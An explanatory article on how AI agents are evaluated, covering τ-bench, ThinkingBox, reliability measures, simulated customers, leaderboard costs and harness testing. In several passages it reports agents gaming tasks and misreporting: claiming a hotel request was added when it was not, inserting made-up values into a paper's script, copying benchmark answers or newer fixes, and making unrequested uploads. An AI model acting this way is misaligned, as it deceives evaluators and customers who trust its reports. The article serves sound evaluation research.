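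The researchers put a proxy, a program that intercepts network requests, between the agent and the documentation site. When the agent requested the release notes, the proxy returned an edited copy. This let them test a new wording in minutes without changing the public page.

They tried about a dozen variations, including moving the tip, rewording it and adding the exact command, but none worked. Then they replaced the tip with a warning that the agent's own approach would cause build failures, and the agent used the command-line program in all five runs. The table gives this result and others from the same project.

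| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Warning that a manual upgrade would fail | Agent used the program in 5 of 5 runs; it had ignored the tip every time |
| Program's output in structured JSON | Correct configuration settings rose from 72 of 85 to 85 of 85 |
| JSONL, with a separate JSON record on each line, instead of JSON | 2.6 times the tokens and worse results on every measure |
| Links to a competing upgrade guide removed | Correct dependencies fell from 34 of 50 to 18 of 50 |
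| Ready-made script supplied | Agent ran it as a script in 0 of 10 runs |

Removing the links made the agent use the command-line program more often. But in four of the five runs, the agent still did not find the program, and it no longer had the other guide to follow. A test that checked only whether the agent used the program would have counted this change as an improvement. In the script experiment, the agent split the script into steps and carried them out one at a time.

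Microsoft suggests that the agent had formed a plan before it read the page, so it treated the tip as optional but had to respond to a warning that the plan would fail. The results fit this explanation, but the experiments did not test it separately.

The evidence is stronger for some rows than others. Microsoft's *Building AX evals that actually work* (2026) recommends at least five runs per version, and treats 5 out of 5 versus 1 out of 5 as a clear difference but 3 versus 2 as ambiguous. The result for the warning easily meets that standard. The JSON result is harder to judge because, if the 85 settings came from five runs of 17 settings each, one bad run could account for all 13 errors in the earlier version.

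A version number can change what an agent does. In another experiment, Microsoft gave coding agents the same incompatible upgrade under two version numbers, 2.0.0 and 1.4.3. By convention, developers use a change from 1.x to 2.0.0 for incompatible updates and a number like 1.4.3 for small fixes. Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked the upgrade in all ten runs when it was labeled 2.0.0 but in only two when it was labeled 1.4.3, and it often left the application broken.

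Programmatic tests with scripted replies would miss all these effects. Gemini CLI's rule of running evaluations when prompts or tools change would catch some of them. But the rule would not trigger an evaluation when another company edits its documentation or mislabels an upgrade, because neither changes the agent's own repository. Scheduled runs can catch such changes if they use the current pages and packages rather than stored copies.

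The test environment can also change the agent's behavior. When Microsoft replaced GitHub with a local copy of a code repository, the agent still uploaded its work when told to, but the rate of unrequested uploads fell by 11 percentage points. Testing for unrequested uploads on a local copy would therefore make the agent look more cautious than it is on GitHub.

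## Customer-service agents graded by the records they leave

Testing whether a customer got the right refund takes more than checking one tool call. The test needs a customer who answers questions, records the agent can change, and a way to compare those records with the correct result. Yao and colleagues combined these in τ-bench in 2024, and several later benchmarks build on their design.

### One airline task from first message to score

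τ-bench has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. In each task a second language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent cannot see. The agent has a written policy and tools that read or change a database. The tools are ordinary Python functions, so the same call on the same records always has the same effect, and the variation between trials comes from the two models.

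In one airline task, the customer wants to change a basic economy flight, which the policy forbids. A simplified run, with invented names and details, goes like this:

1. The harness loads the database and gives the agent the policy and the tools. It tells the customer model that it is Ana Ruiz, who wants to fly to Seattle a day later. If the airline can't change her booking, she will accept a cancellation and the cheapest economy seat on the new date, paid for with her credit card.
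2. The customer model opens with a request to move the flight.
3. The agent asks for a customer number and a booking number, and the customer model supplies them.
4. The agent looks up the booking, sees that the ticket is basic economy, and finds the rule against changes in the policy.
5. The agent explains the rule and offers to cancel and rebook, which the policy allows because Ana bought the ticket that morning. The customer model agrees.
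6. The agent calls the cancellation tool, searches for flights and books the cheapest one.
7. The customer model writes a stop marker, and the harness ends the conversation.
8. Code compares the database with the expected one, which contains the cancellation, the new booking and no other changes.

The score has two parts, each either 0 or 1:

r = r_action × r_output

The first part is 1 if the final database is identical to the expected one. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain all the information the task requires, such as the amount of a refund. The agent can ask its questions in any order and look up anything. But the trial fails if it charges the wrong card, adds a suitcase, or gives in to Ana and changes the original flight, even though that change would please her.

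This grading works only if each task has exactly one correct ending. If Ana's instructions didn't mention a credit card, the customer model might choose a gift card in one trial and a credit card in the next, and the code would fail an agent that did everything right. Yao and colleagues therefore ran trial conversations and rewrote the instructions until they found no more ambiguities. For the shop, they ran every task more than 40 times and inspected the ones the agent rarely or never solved.

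In τ²-bench, a later version of τ-bench, the customer in a telecoms task can also use tools, which *MUA-RL* compares to technical support, where both sides have to act. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) adds customers' emotions, which τ-bench and τ²-bench leave out. It has ten domains and 173 tools, and its tasks need an average of 6.5 tool calls, compared with 3.0 in τ-bench. *Agent-Diff* (2026) applies the same kind of grading to business software. It compares the environment before and after the run, so a test can also fail an agent that deletes or edits unrelated records.

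### ThinkingBox

Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* begins with a hotel guest who asks for a quiet room. The agent finds the booking and replies that it has added the request, but the special-requests field is still empty, which the guest would discover at check-in.

ThinkingBox is the software that runs such tests, and its benchmark has 507 tasks in five invented companies: a shop, a hotel chain, a car insurer, a bank's internal IT desk and a consulting firm's IT and staff desk. In simplified form, the quiet-room test checks two things:

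```python
assert final_db_hash == expected_db_hash
assert judge.yes(reply, "Does the reply warn that the room is not guaranteed?")
```

The first line passes only if the booking contains the request, the support ticket has the right resolution and every other record is correct. If the hashes differ, the software lists the fields that don't match. The second line uses an LLM judge because an agent can phrase the warning in many ways. Only 30 of the 507 tasks have a question for a judge.

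The software gives every trial its own copy of the tools, loaded with the same records, and shuts that copy down afterwards. Because each copy is separate, the software can run many trials at once without one agent's refund appearing in another agent's database. The agent can't see the functions that load the records and collect the final state.

In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran each of 18 models 20 times on every task, for a total of 10,140 trials per model. The table shows results for six of the models, with percentages calculated from the paper's counts.

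| Model | Average success | Tasks passed at least once | Tasks passed all 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 401 (79%) | 241 (48%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 462 (91%) | 128 (25%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 440 (87%) | 82 (16%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 360 (71%) | 231 (46%) |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 476 (94%) | 68 (13%) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 453 (89%) | 38 (7%) |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 have almost the same average, with a difference within the margin of error. But Opus 5 has nearly twice as many tasks that it passes on every attempt, while GPT-5.4 has more that it passes at least once. Kimi K3 solves the most tasks at least once, but only 68 of them reliably.

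The third column is of little use to a company that lets an agent deal with customers unsupervised. Each benchmark trial starts from a clean database, but in a real shop a failed attempt may already have refunded the wrong order, and the next attempt starts from the altered records. Passing at least once in 20 trials is therefore not the same as succeeding after retries.

The last column is a count because the paper's figures for pass^20 are harder to interpret. Li and colleagues estimate the chance of 20 successes on a task as (c/20)^20, where c is the number of successful trials in 20. A task with 19 successes therefore contributes 0.36, although the agent failed it once. This method gives 30.6% for GPT-5.4. According to Microsoft's earlier account, the model passed 25.25% of tasks all 20 times.

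An average over all tasks also hides differences between companies. Opus 5 succeeded in 81% of trials at the shop and 50% at the hotel chain. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded in 69% at the shop and only 8% at the insurer, so a team that tested it only on retail tasks would have learned little about how it handles insurance claims.

### Failures that looked finished

Li and colleagues also checked how many failures a weaker grader would have missed. They searched 79,853 failed trials from 12 models for signs that the agent had finished normally.

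| Signs of completion | Failed trials that showed them |
|---|---|
| Final message with the completion marker and no question | 67,763 (85%) |
| The same, plus at least one call to a tool that changes records | 64,586 (81%) |
| The same, plus no explicit error in the last tool result | 53,697 (67%) |

An agent can end normally by explaining that it could not help, so a normal ending is not always a claim of success. The study doesn't count explicit false claims like the one about the quiet room. A normal ending is also weak evidence of success. The 12 models passed 41,827 trials, and even if all of those ended normally, they would make up only 38% of the normal endings. That share would be higher for a stronger group of models.

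The database comparison also shows what went wrong. In 43% of the failed trials, the agent had made a change it should not have made, and in 25% an expected change was missing. A test that checked only for the expected refund would miss a second, unwanted refund.

In one failed trial, a bank employee with read-only access to an admin program asked for permission to edit. The agent correctly checked the employee's role and current access, then called the tool that grants access. The tool returned an error because the employee already had access to the program, and the agent did not recover. On average, the researchers class 80% of a model's failures as tool problems of this kind. But they put a failed trial in this group whenever it fits, even if it also fits another, so the figure doesn't show that tool errors caused 80% of the failures.

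### Reliability as four separate properties

Repeated runs measure only one way an agent can be unreliable. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) borrows a wider definition of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and groups its twelve measures into four categories.

| Dimension | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, similar actions and similar costs |
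| Robustness | How much success drops when they rephrase the instructions, make tools fail or change data formats |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence in its own work matches its success |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, such as verifying a customer's identity, and how serious the violations are |

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on τ-bench's airline tasks and on 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web browsing and work with files. Each model attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the provider allowed it. The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. They report safety separately because an average could hide the danger of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster in the other 1%.

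Accuracy rose much more than the reliability score over 24 months of model releases. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Models that could solve a task often did not solve it on every attempt, which left a gap between pass@k and pass^k. They handled broken tools well but reworded requests less well, so "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" could produce different results. Recent models broke fewer customer-service rules, but the most common violation was still a wrong charge or refund.

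In late November 2026, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings*, a Princeton web page that accompanies the study, still reported only small improvements in reliability. It adds that a 90% success rate may be good enough when a person reviews the agent's work but is unacceptable in unsupervised customer service if nobody can predict the failures.

The finding depends on how the researchers define reliability. If p is the success rate on a task, they measure the consistency of outcomes as

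C = (2p − 1)²

averaged over all tasks. An agent that succeeds in all five runs scores 1, and so does one that fails in all five. An agent that succeeds in four scores 0.36. The researchers chose this formula so that consistency would not simply repeat the accuracy score. But suppose an agent's success rate on every task rises from 10% to 90%. Its consistency is 0.64 both before and after, while its chance of five successes in a row rises from almost zero to 59%. Customers would find it far more dependable, and this measure would show no improvement.

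Newer models had little room to improve their robustness scores because most models already did almost as well with broken tools as with working ones.

ThinkingBox's results show how much the definition of reliability matters. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 70 tasks in all 20 trials, and Opus 5 passed 241. Average success about doubled, from 32% to 66.5%, so by this measure reliability rose faster than accuracy. That is one pair of models on one benchmark, and the number of tasks passed in all 20 trials was lower for GPT-5.6 Sol than for the older GPT-5.4. Still, the claim that reliability lags behind accuracy holds for the score that Rabanser and colleagues use, but not for every sensible measure. Their rephrasing tests are useful under any of these measures, because repeating an identical request 20 times cannot show whether an agent fails when the request is worded differently.

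### Faulty tasks and agents that do nothing

All these figures depend on the expected database being correct. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit by Cuadron and colleagues had found errors in the other 24, such as wrong expected results and ambiguous instructions. They compared the two sets and found significantly higher accuracy on the clean one.

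Predictability also improved. If the expected result is wrong, an agent that solves the task correctly and reports high confidence looks overconfident. Consistency did not reliably improve, probably because an agent that fails a faulty task every time is as consistent as one that passes it every time. Removing faulty tasks also makes the benchmark less precise, because with 26 tasks, each one counts for almost 4 percentage points in a single run.

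An agent can pass some tasks by doing nothing. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tried an agent that returned only empty replies. It passed 38% of the airline tasks, while a GPT-4o agent that read the policy and tried to help had scored 35%. In the tasks that the empty-reply agent passed, the customer asks for something the policy forbids, so the correct outcome is an unchanged database.

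Repeating the trials would not expose the empty agent, because it passes the same tasks every time. Its pass^k stays at 38% for every k, while a real agent's falls as k grows.

Another 2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the shop's tasks require the agent to give information, and the grader checks whether the right text appears anywhere in the agent's messages. An agent can pass these tasks by copying out the entire database, which would be a serious data leak in a real shop.

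Zhu and colleagues recommend making the expected state complicated enough that an agent cannot reach it by accident. For example, a benchmark could require the agent to close a support ticket with the correct reason for refusing the customer's request. ThinkingBox's reviewers check that each test fails an agent that does nothing. Developers can also run such an agent through the whole suite without any calls to the agent's model, then recheck any task it passes.

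### When the agent finds a better answer

In a τ²-bench task about booking a flight, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and used it to get the customer a better result than the test writers expected. The final database didn't match the expected one, so the trial failed. Anthropic mentions the case as an example of models finding solutions that a fixed test marks as failures.

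Whether the agent deserved to pass depends on whose interests it was supposed to serve. The policy allowed the booking, and the customer was better off. The airline might disagree, since companies usually close the loopholes they discover. The expected database reflected one answer to this question, but the agent's policy didn't state it.

Zhu and colleagues advise benchmark writers to accept every end state that a successful agent could reach. This is easy when a shop may refund either of two cards, because the test can list both results, but much harder when the agent could use a loophole that nobody has noticed. Li and colleagues avoid the problem by excluding tasks with several defensible endings. Their grader is less likely to reject good work, but the benchmark leaves out the judgement calls that a support worker would discuss with a manager. A failed trial in which the agent broke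 no written rule is worth reading, because the policy or the test may need to change.

### Simulated customers and real ones

The model that plays the customer can make a task easier or harder. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customers in all 165 of τ-bench's tasks, then ran the same tasks with 31 language models in that role. Every run used the same GPT-5.2 agent.

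The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time when people played the customer. It did better with most general-purpose models in that role, reaching 77.8% with some. Differences in the transcripts may explain the gap. About 29% of the people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o was polite three times as often. The simulated customers tended to give their name, email address and order number all at once, while people often gave only some of these and waited for the agent to ask for the rest. People also got angry when the agent made a mistake, whereas the models politely tried something else.

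More capable models were not reliably better at imitating people. The agent did worse with four models that other researchers had trained to simulate people or users than it did with real people, apparently because those models followed their role instructions poorly. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to behave more like the people in the study, some of its habits moved closer to theirs, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

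In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran τ-bench's shop tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulated customers made the agent look too good on moderately difficult tasks and too bad on hard ones, so a team can't correct the scores by subtracting a fixed amount from each. Changing only the model that simulated the customer moved the agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. The simulations were least accurate for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

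Customer models can also break their instructions. *UserProxyBench* (2026) points out that if a customer model reveals information too early, invents a fact or ends the conversation too soon, the agent no longer faces the intended task, even if the agent's score stays the same. A model that follows its instructions perfectly can still be unrealistic, for example by being far more patient than any real customer.

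Li and colleagues audited 19,390 replies from ThinkingBox's simulated customer. Two LLM judges flagged 6.3% as containing a contradiction or an important unsupported claim. Human reviewers confirmed only about half of a sample of the flagged replies, so the true rate may be nearer 3%. The share of replies flagged ranged from 0.4% in conversations with one agent to 24% in conversations with another. If human review confirmed a gap that large, some agents would have faced a less reliable customer than others, even though the customer model and instructions were the same for all of them.

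The audit also showed that the simulated customer sent nothing after its opening message in 39% of the 15,000 conversations the researchers sampled. Those trials still test whether the agent can follow a policy and update records, but not whether it can draw information out of a customer.

### When customers disagree with the database

Zhou and colleagues asked the people in their study whether the agent had succeeded. Participants thought it had in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench's code had marked as failures, and thought it had failed or only partly succeeded in 33% of those the code had marked as successes.

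The researchers conclude that the automatic score captures little of what customers care about. But customers' judgments are not a reliable standard either. Customers may call a conversation a success when the agent gives them a refund that the policy forbids, or a failure when it rightly refuses their request. The customer in Microsoft's example would have been satisfied until check-in. Some of the disagreement must also come from τ-bench's faulty tasks, since the study used the original set.

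The database check shows whether the company's records are right, while the survey shows how the customer felt about the conversation. In this study, customers gave the agent similar ratings for efficiency and overall quality whether or not it had passed the code's check, so a team that cares about both accurate records and customer experience has to measure both.

### Compared with scripted replies

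The developers of the refund agent may want to know what happens when a customer doesn't give an order number. They can use a scripted model reply to check that the harness sends the agent's question to the customer and waits for an answer. To find out how often the real model asks for the number or guesses it, and whether a wrong guess leads to a refund on someone else's order, they can run it with a simulated customer. They can let the agent make that mistake hundreds of times because no real money is involved. They still need scripted tests for rare cases such as the $5,000 refund.

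The simulated shop is much simpler than a real one. The largest of ThinkingBox's five sets of records has 231 rows, so an agent that searches for a customer by surname will rarely find several matches. The records change only when the agent changes them, whereas in a real shop a colleague may edit the order or a parcel may arrive during the conversation. ThinkingBox's customers never change their minds, misremember a date or lose patience, because their instructions forbid it.

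An agent can also leave the database correct but misinform the customer. In 477 of ThinkingBox's 507 tasks, the code doesn't check the agent's final message, so an agent could refund the kettle correctly, tell the customer that the refund had failed, and still pass. The customer might then ask for the money again.

Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly with simulated customers and then repeating a smaller selection of tasks with people. The selection should cover every domain and include both easy and hard tasks. If the agents rank differently with people, the simulated scores are not a reliable basis for choosing between them.

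## The Holistic Agent Leaderboard and the cost of running live evaluations

Most agent benchmarks come with their own software, so testing an agent on several used to require setting each one up separately. A team led by Princeton University built the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) to run many benchmarks through a single evaluation harness. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2025) describes the harness and reports the results of 21,730 trials with nine models on nine benchmarks. The trials cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each.

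### The parts of an evaluation harness

One of the nine benchmarks, CORE-Bench, tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of a scientific paper from its code and data. The agent has to install the right software, run the code and answer questions about the output. The table shows what each part of the harness does when an agent attempts the benchmark's 45 hardest tasks.

| Part | What it does |
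|---|---|
| Task set | Supplies each paper's code and data, the questions and any time limit |
| Adapter | Passes the task to the agent and collects its answers |
| Clean environment | Starts a new container or virtual machine for each task and deletes it afterwards |
| Parallel runner | Runs many tasks at once, up to a set limit |
| Transcript log | Records every model call and tool call, labelled with the task |
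| Grader | Compares the agent's answers with the stored results |
| Cost accounting | Counts tokens and multiplies them by the model's price |
| Aggregation | Combines the results into an accuracy and a total cost for the leaderboard |

The adapter is a single Python function that the agent's developer writes. In simplified form:

```python
def run(input, **kwargs):
    answers = {}
    for task_id, task in input.items():
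        answers[task_id] = my_agent.solve(task)
    return answers
```

The code inside `solve` can do anything, so the harness can run agents with very different designs, and one agent can attempt several benchmarks. A developer can first run an agent on a laptop without isolation, then move it to containers or virtual machines without changing its code.

Running trials on hundreds of virtual machines cut evaluation time from weeks to hours. However, many simultaneous requests can exceed a model provider's limits and slow the agents, so Kapoor and colleagues warn that their timings may not reflect ordinary use.

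Anthropic describes Harbor, another open tool, as a way to run agents in containers, with one format for tasks and graders. Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on command-line work, is distributed through Harbor. According to Epoch AI, a Terminal-Bench task is a folder with an instruction, a container environment and a test script. The task is easy to share because the folder has everything needed to run and grade it, but someone has to convert older benchmarks to the format. HAL instead wraps each benchmark's existing data and scoring code.

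### What a run costs

Costs vary widely around the average of $1.84. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) collected the costs of individual runs from HAL, where a run is one agent's attempt at every task in a benchmark.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Median cost of a run | Highest cost of a run | Median cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified Mini (software issues) | 50 | $163 | $1,600 | $3.26 |
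| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing papers) | 45 | $66 | $510 | $1.47 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 65 | $67 | $625 | $1.03 |
| Online Mind2Web (websites) | 300 | $276 | $1,610 | $0.92 |
| GAIA (research questions) | 165 | $140 | $2,829 | $0.85 |
| τ-bench airline (customer service) | 50 | $22 | $180 | $0.44 |
| USACO (competitive programming) | 307 | $56 | $276 | $0.18 |

Price is one reason for the spread. When HAL ran its trials, a million input tokens cost $15 with Claude Opus 4.1 and $0.10 with Gemini 2.0 Flash. The number of steps also matters, because the harness sends the whole history to the model at every step. Suppose each step adds 2,000 tokens. Over 30 steps, the agent sends

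2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 30) = 930,000 tokens

which cost about $14 with Opus 4.1 and 9 cents with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Over 60 steps it sends 3.66 million tokens, so twice as many steps cost nearly four times as much. Many providers charge less for text they have recently processed, but HAL's figures mostly leave out this discount, so actual bills can be lower.

The agent harness can change the cost of running the same model. On the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $169 in CORE-Agent, HAL's harness for the benchmark, and solved 42% of the tasks. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, it cost $87 and solved 78%.

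Agents that cost more to run are often not much more accurate. On Online Mind2Web, one agent with GPT-5 reached 42% accuracy for $171, while another with Claude Sonnet 4 reached 40% for $1,577. Kapoor and colleagues cite this as an example of the agent harness's effect, but the two agents also used different models. They recommend looking at the Pareto frontier, the set of agents for which no alternative is both cheaper and more accurate. The most expensive model was on that frontier in only one of the nine benchmarks.

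### More reasoning, but not always better results

HAL also compared four models at lower and higher reasoning settings. According to the paper's abstract, more reasoning reduced accuracy in the majority of runs, but the detailed result is that accuracy was equal or lower in 21 of 36 comparisons. This is weak evidence of harm, because if the setting made no difference and there were no ties, chance would produce 21 or more such results about one time in five, and ties make them more likely. The comparisons do show that users could not count on extra reasoning to improve results. They may not apply to longer reasoning, since the high setting gave Anthropic's models a budget of only 4,096 tokens.

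More recent models show a similar trade-off. The AI data company Snorkel AI runs a coding benchmark with 196 checkpoints. At medium effort, GPT-6 Astra cost $1.33 per checkpoint and passed 29 checkpoints on the strictest measure. At the highest setting listed, it cost $3.87 per checkpoint and passed 32. The two runs used different versions of the Codex harness, so the small gain may not come from the extra reasoning. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 28 at medium effort for $0.99 per checkpoint, or about $194 for the whole benchmark.

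### The price of repeating a run

Kapoor and colleagues ran most agents only once because repeats were too expensive. They did not run Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web after estimating that it would cost about $20,000. Relying on single runs is a serious weakness because an unchanged agent's score can differ by several points between runs, as Bjarnason and colleagues found on a benchmark of 500 coding tasks. HAL's version of that benchmark has only 50 tasks, so each one counts for 2 points.

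Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) calculates that running HAL's evaluation eight times would cost about $320,000. Some newer benchmarks cost far more per run. Testing one agent on PaperBench, which requires the agent to replicate 20 machine-learning papers, costs about $9,500. The article argues that such prices limit independent evaluation to those who can afford it, often the companies that build the models.

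Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* now lists 26,597 trials, but its team has paused adding new models so it can focus on reliability, the subject of the study by Rabanser and colleagues.

### Estimating a score from fewer tasks

A team that evaluates an agent every day can use past results to choose which tasks to run. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) studies a Meta data-analysis agent with tens of thousands of monthly users. The agent's benchmark has 519 questions and takes about three hours to run. The paper uses 287 earlier runs to develop several ways of estimating the full score, then tests them on 287 later runs.

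One method first estimates how hard each question is, using the Rasch model from educational testing:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(β − θ))

Here θ is the agent's ability in a run and β is the question's difficulty. When they are equal, the agent has a 50% chance of passing. To choose 200 questions, She and Lin sorted all 519 by difficulty, divided them into 200 groups of nearly equal size and took the middle question from each. The estimated score is the average of the 200 results, each weighted by the size of its group.

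Another method, adaptive testing, chooses each question based on the agent's earlier answers. In the Rasch model, the information a question provides about the agent's ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the agent passes. This is 0.25 when p is 50% but only 0.09 when p is 90%, because an expected pass reveals little. The best version in the study estimated several abilities instead of one.

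The table gives the average difference between the estimate and the score from the full benchmark, in percentage points.

| Method | About 100 questions | About 200 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 2.94 | 1.79 |
| Fixed set covering all difficulties | 2.71 | 1.43 |
| Adaptive test with several abilities | 1.97 | 1.03 |
| Old results for stable questions, new runs for the rest | 7.36 | 4.62 |

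Reusing old results did worst. This method skips questions that the agent has almost always passed or almost always failed, so it reports the old results for those questions even if a new version of the agent behaves differently.

She and Lin deployed the fixed set, although adaptive testing was more accurate. An adaptive test has to wait for answers before choosing the next question, while a fixed set can run in parallel. With a fixed set, developers can also compare two versions question by question. The set worked almost as well on five other families of agents, with an average error of 1.49 points at 200 questions.

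However, She and Lin did not measure how many regressions the smaller set would miss. With 200 fixed questions, the other 319 never run, so a change that breaks only those goes unnoticed. They recommend running the full benchmark periodically and choosing a new set after major changes to the agent.

### Ranking agents with fewer tasks

Ranking agents takes fewer tasks than estimating their scores. Ndzomga's method runs only tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved, since tasks that almost every agent passes or fails do little to distinguish them. This removed 44% to 70% of the tasks, depending on the benchmark. To test the method on unfamiliar agents, Ndzomga chose tasks using results from agents on some harnesses, then ranked agents on a different harness. Across six benchmarks, the correlation with the full ranking averaged 0.93, where 1 means identical order. Score estimates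 were much less reliable.

The method needs full results from at least five to ten agents before it can start. It also failed on SciCode, where only four of the 65 tasks were in the middle range.

Ndzomga's filter is a poor choice for catching regressions. Anthropic advises building a regression suite from tasks the agent passes nearly every time, so that any drop in the pass rate is a warning. The filter removes such tasks. A shop that used it to test the refund agent might lose every ordinary refund task because all the earlier agents had handled them correctly.

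Two other methods from 2026 report close agreement with full rankings:

- *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) drew random sets of 15 tasks from each benchmark. The average rank correlation was 0.93, at an estimated saving of 82%. With 30 tasks it was 0.98.
- *EarlyEval* (2026) stops a trial once a program trained on other agents' transcripts can predict whether it will succeed. On one benchmark, the correlation was 0.991 across 16 agents, and only three moved by one place.

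Hugging Face's article estimated that costs could be reduced by a factor of 2 to 3.5 for agent benchmarks, compared with 100 to 200 for benchmarks that only ask a model questions. A saving of 82% is a reduction by a factor of about 5.5. If that saving applied to HAL, eight repeats would cost about $58,000 instead of $320,000, which is still more than the original study cost.

These methods reproduce the full benchmark's ranking, including any errors in it. Stopping trials early also loses part of the transcript. An agent that would have deleted an unrelated file after fixing a bug might pass because the trial ended before the deletion.

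### What the transcripts revealed

Kapoor and colleagues searched 2,184 transcripts from four benchmarks with Docent, a tool that uses a language model to find specified behaviours. They wrote descriptions of behaviours such as taking shortcuts or breaking instructions, and the model flagged transcripts that matched.

AssistantBench asks agents to find information online. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard paper reports eight cases in which an agent came across the correct answer in a copy of the benchmark on Hugging Face or in a research paper. In two of the three examples it describes, the agent continued without using the answer. A reader could not tell from the score alone whether an agent had done the research or copied the result.

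Other shortcuts were clearer. On CORE-Bench, an agent using DeepSeek V3 could not get a paper's script to run, so it edited the file and inserted made-up values. Instead of running the experiment, another agent, using o4-mini, guessed from general knowledge which of two methods would use more energy.

Transcripts also showed how serious the failures were. In τ-bench's simulated airline, Claude Opus 4.1 charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer with a $1,000 budget. In another trial, it bought a ticket with the wrong credit card and could not reverse the payment. Such trials score zero. A trial in which the agent gives up also scores zero, although a real airline would much prefer that failure.

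These examples came from an agent harness that the researchers later excluded. Its prompt included sample conversations from the τ-bench repository, some of which were taken from the test tasks. The team noticed this while analyzing the transcripts, after spending about $1,000 on the runs. A programmatic test that compared the samples with the test tasks could have caught the leak before the runs.

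People agreed with 87% to 100% of the Docent flags they checked, depending on the benchmark. The researchers did not measure how many problems Docent missed, so its counts may be too low.

Agents have since found other shortcuts. On Senior SWE-bench, a coding benchmark, some copied fixes from newer releases of the software they were supposed to repair. Snorkel AI's *Benchmarks for what frontier AI hasn't solved* notes that five tasks no longer count towards the score as a result.

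### How CORE-Bench went from 42% to 95%

Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench rose for two separate reasons. The HAL team explains them in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, written in December 2025 after the researcher Nicholas Carlini reran the benchmark.

Replacing CORE-Agent with Claude Code, a change to the agent rather than a correction of its grade, raised the score from 42% to 78%. The same change lowered Claude Opus 4.1's score from 51% to 42%, so the older model did better than the newer one in CORE-Agent and much worse in Claude Code. HAL had used the same harness for different models to make comparisons fair, but a harness can suit one model better than another. The team suggests that newer Claude models may be tuned for Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may limit more capable models, but it did not test either explanation.

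Correcting the grading raised Opus 4.5's score from 78% to 95%. When the team built the benchmark, they ran each paper's code three times and accepted answers within a range based on how much the results varied. If all three results were identical, the range was a single value, so the grader rejected tiny differences caused by rounding. Some questions were also ambiguous. The team checked Opus 4.5's answers by hand and accepted them on eight tasks. They removed another task because the paper's data was no longer online.

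Only Opus 4.5's run received this manual check, so its 95% cannot be compared with the automatic scores of other agents. The faults had gone unnoticed partly because the best agents solved only about 20% of the tasks when the benchmark was new. As agents improve, faulty tasks make up a larger share of the remaining failures.

### Memory limits and scores

The machine that runs a trial can also affect the result. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment that ran the same Claude model and agent harness on the same Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks under six computing resource settings. The strictest setting stopped a container as soon as it used more than the task's recommended amount, and the most generous had no limit. The score was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than under the strictest setting.

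Increasing resources to about three times the recommended amount mainly prevented crashes. The share of trials with infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the score barely changed because most of the agents that crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, the score rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6, because agents could use methods that need more memory. On a statistics task, for example, some models begin by installing large software packages. Under a tight limit, the container runs out of memory during the installation, but a model that writes the calculation itself can still succeed.

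The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic recommends setting a guaranteed amount of memory and a higher limit at which the container stops, and publishing both. It also advises being sceptical of leads of less than 3 points unless the set-ups match. Terminal-Bench's developers used Anthropic's method to set time, processor and memory limits for version 4.0, which has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0.

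### Testing the evaluation harness

An evaluation harness is mostly ordinary code, so it needs programmatic tests of its own. Faults in its tasks and graders are common. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re checked Terminal-Bench 2.0 with automated tests and an LLM judge and found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks. Fixing the defects raised scores by up to 12 points across 19 agents but barely changed the ranking. The defects had also wasted money, because 28.8% of the tokens in failed trials on the changed tasks had gone into work that the corrected benchmark accepts.

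Anthropic recommends writing a reference solution for each task, a known answer that passes all the graders. A test can replace the agent with a script that submits this solution, and then with one that does nothing:

```python
def test_every_task():
    for task in benchmark:
        assert run_trial(task, ReferenceAgent()).passed
        assert not run_trial(task, EmptyAgent()).passed

def test_clean_environment():
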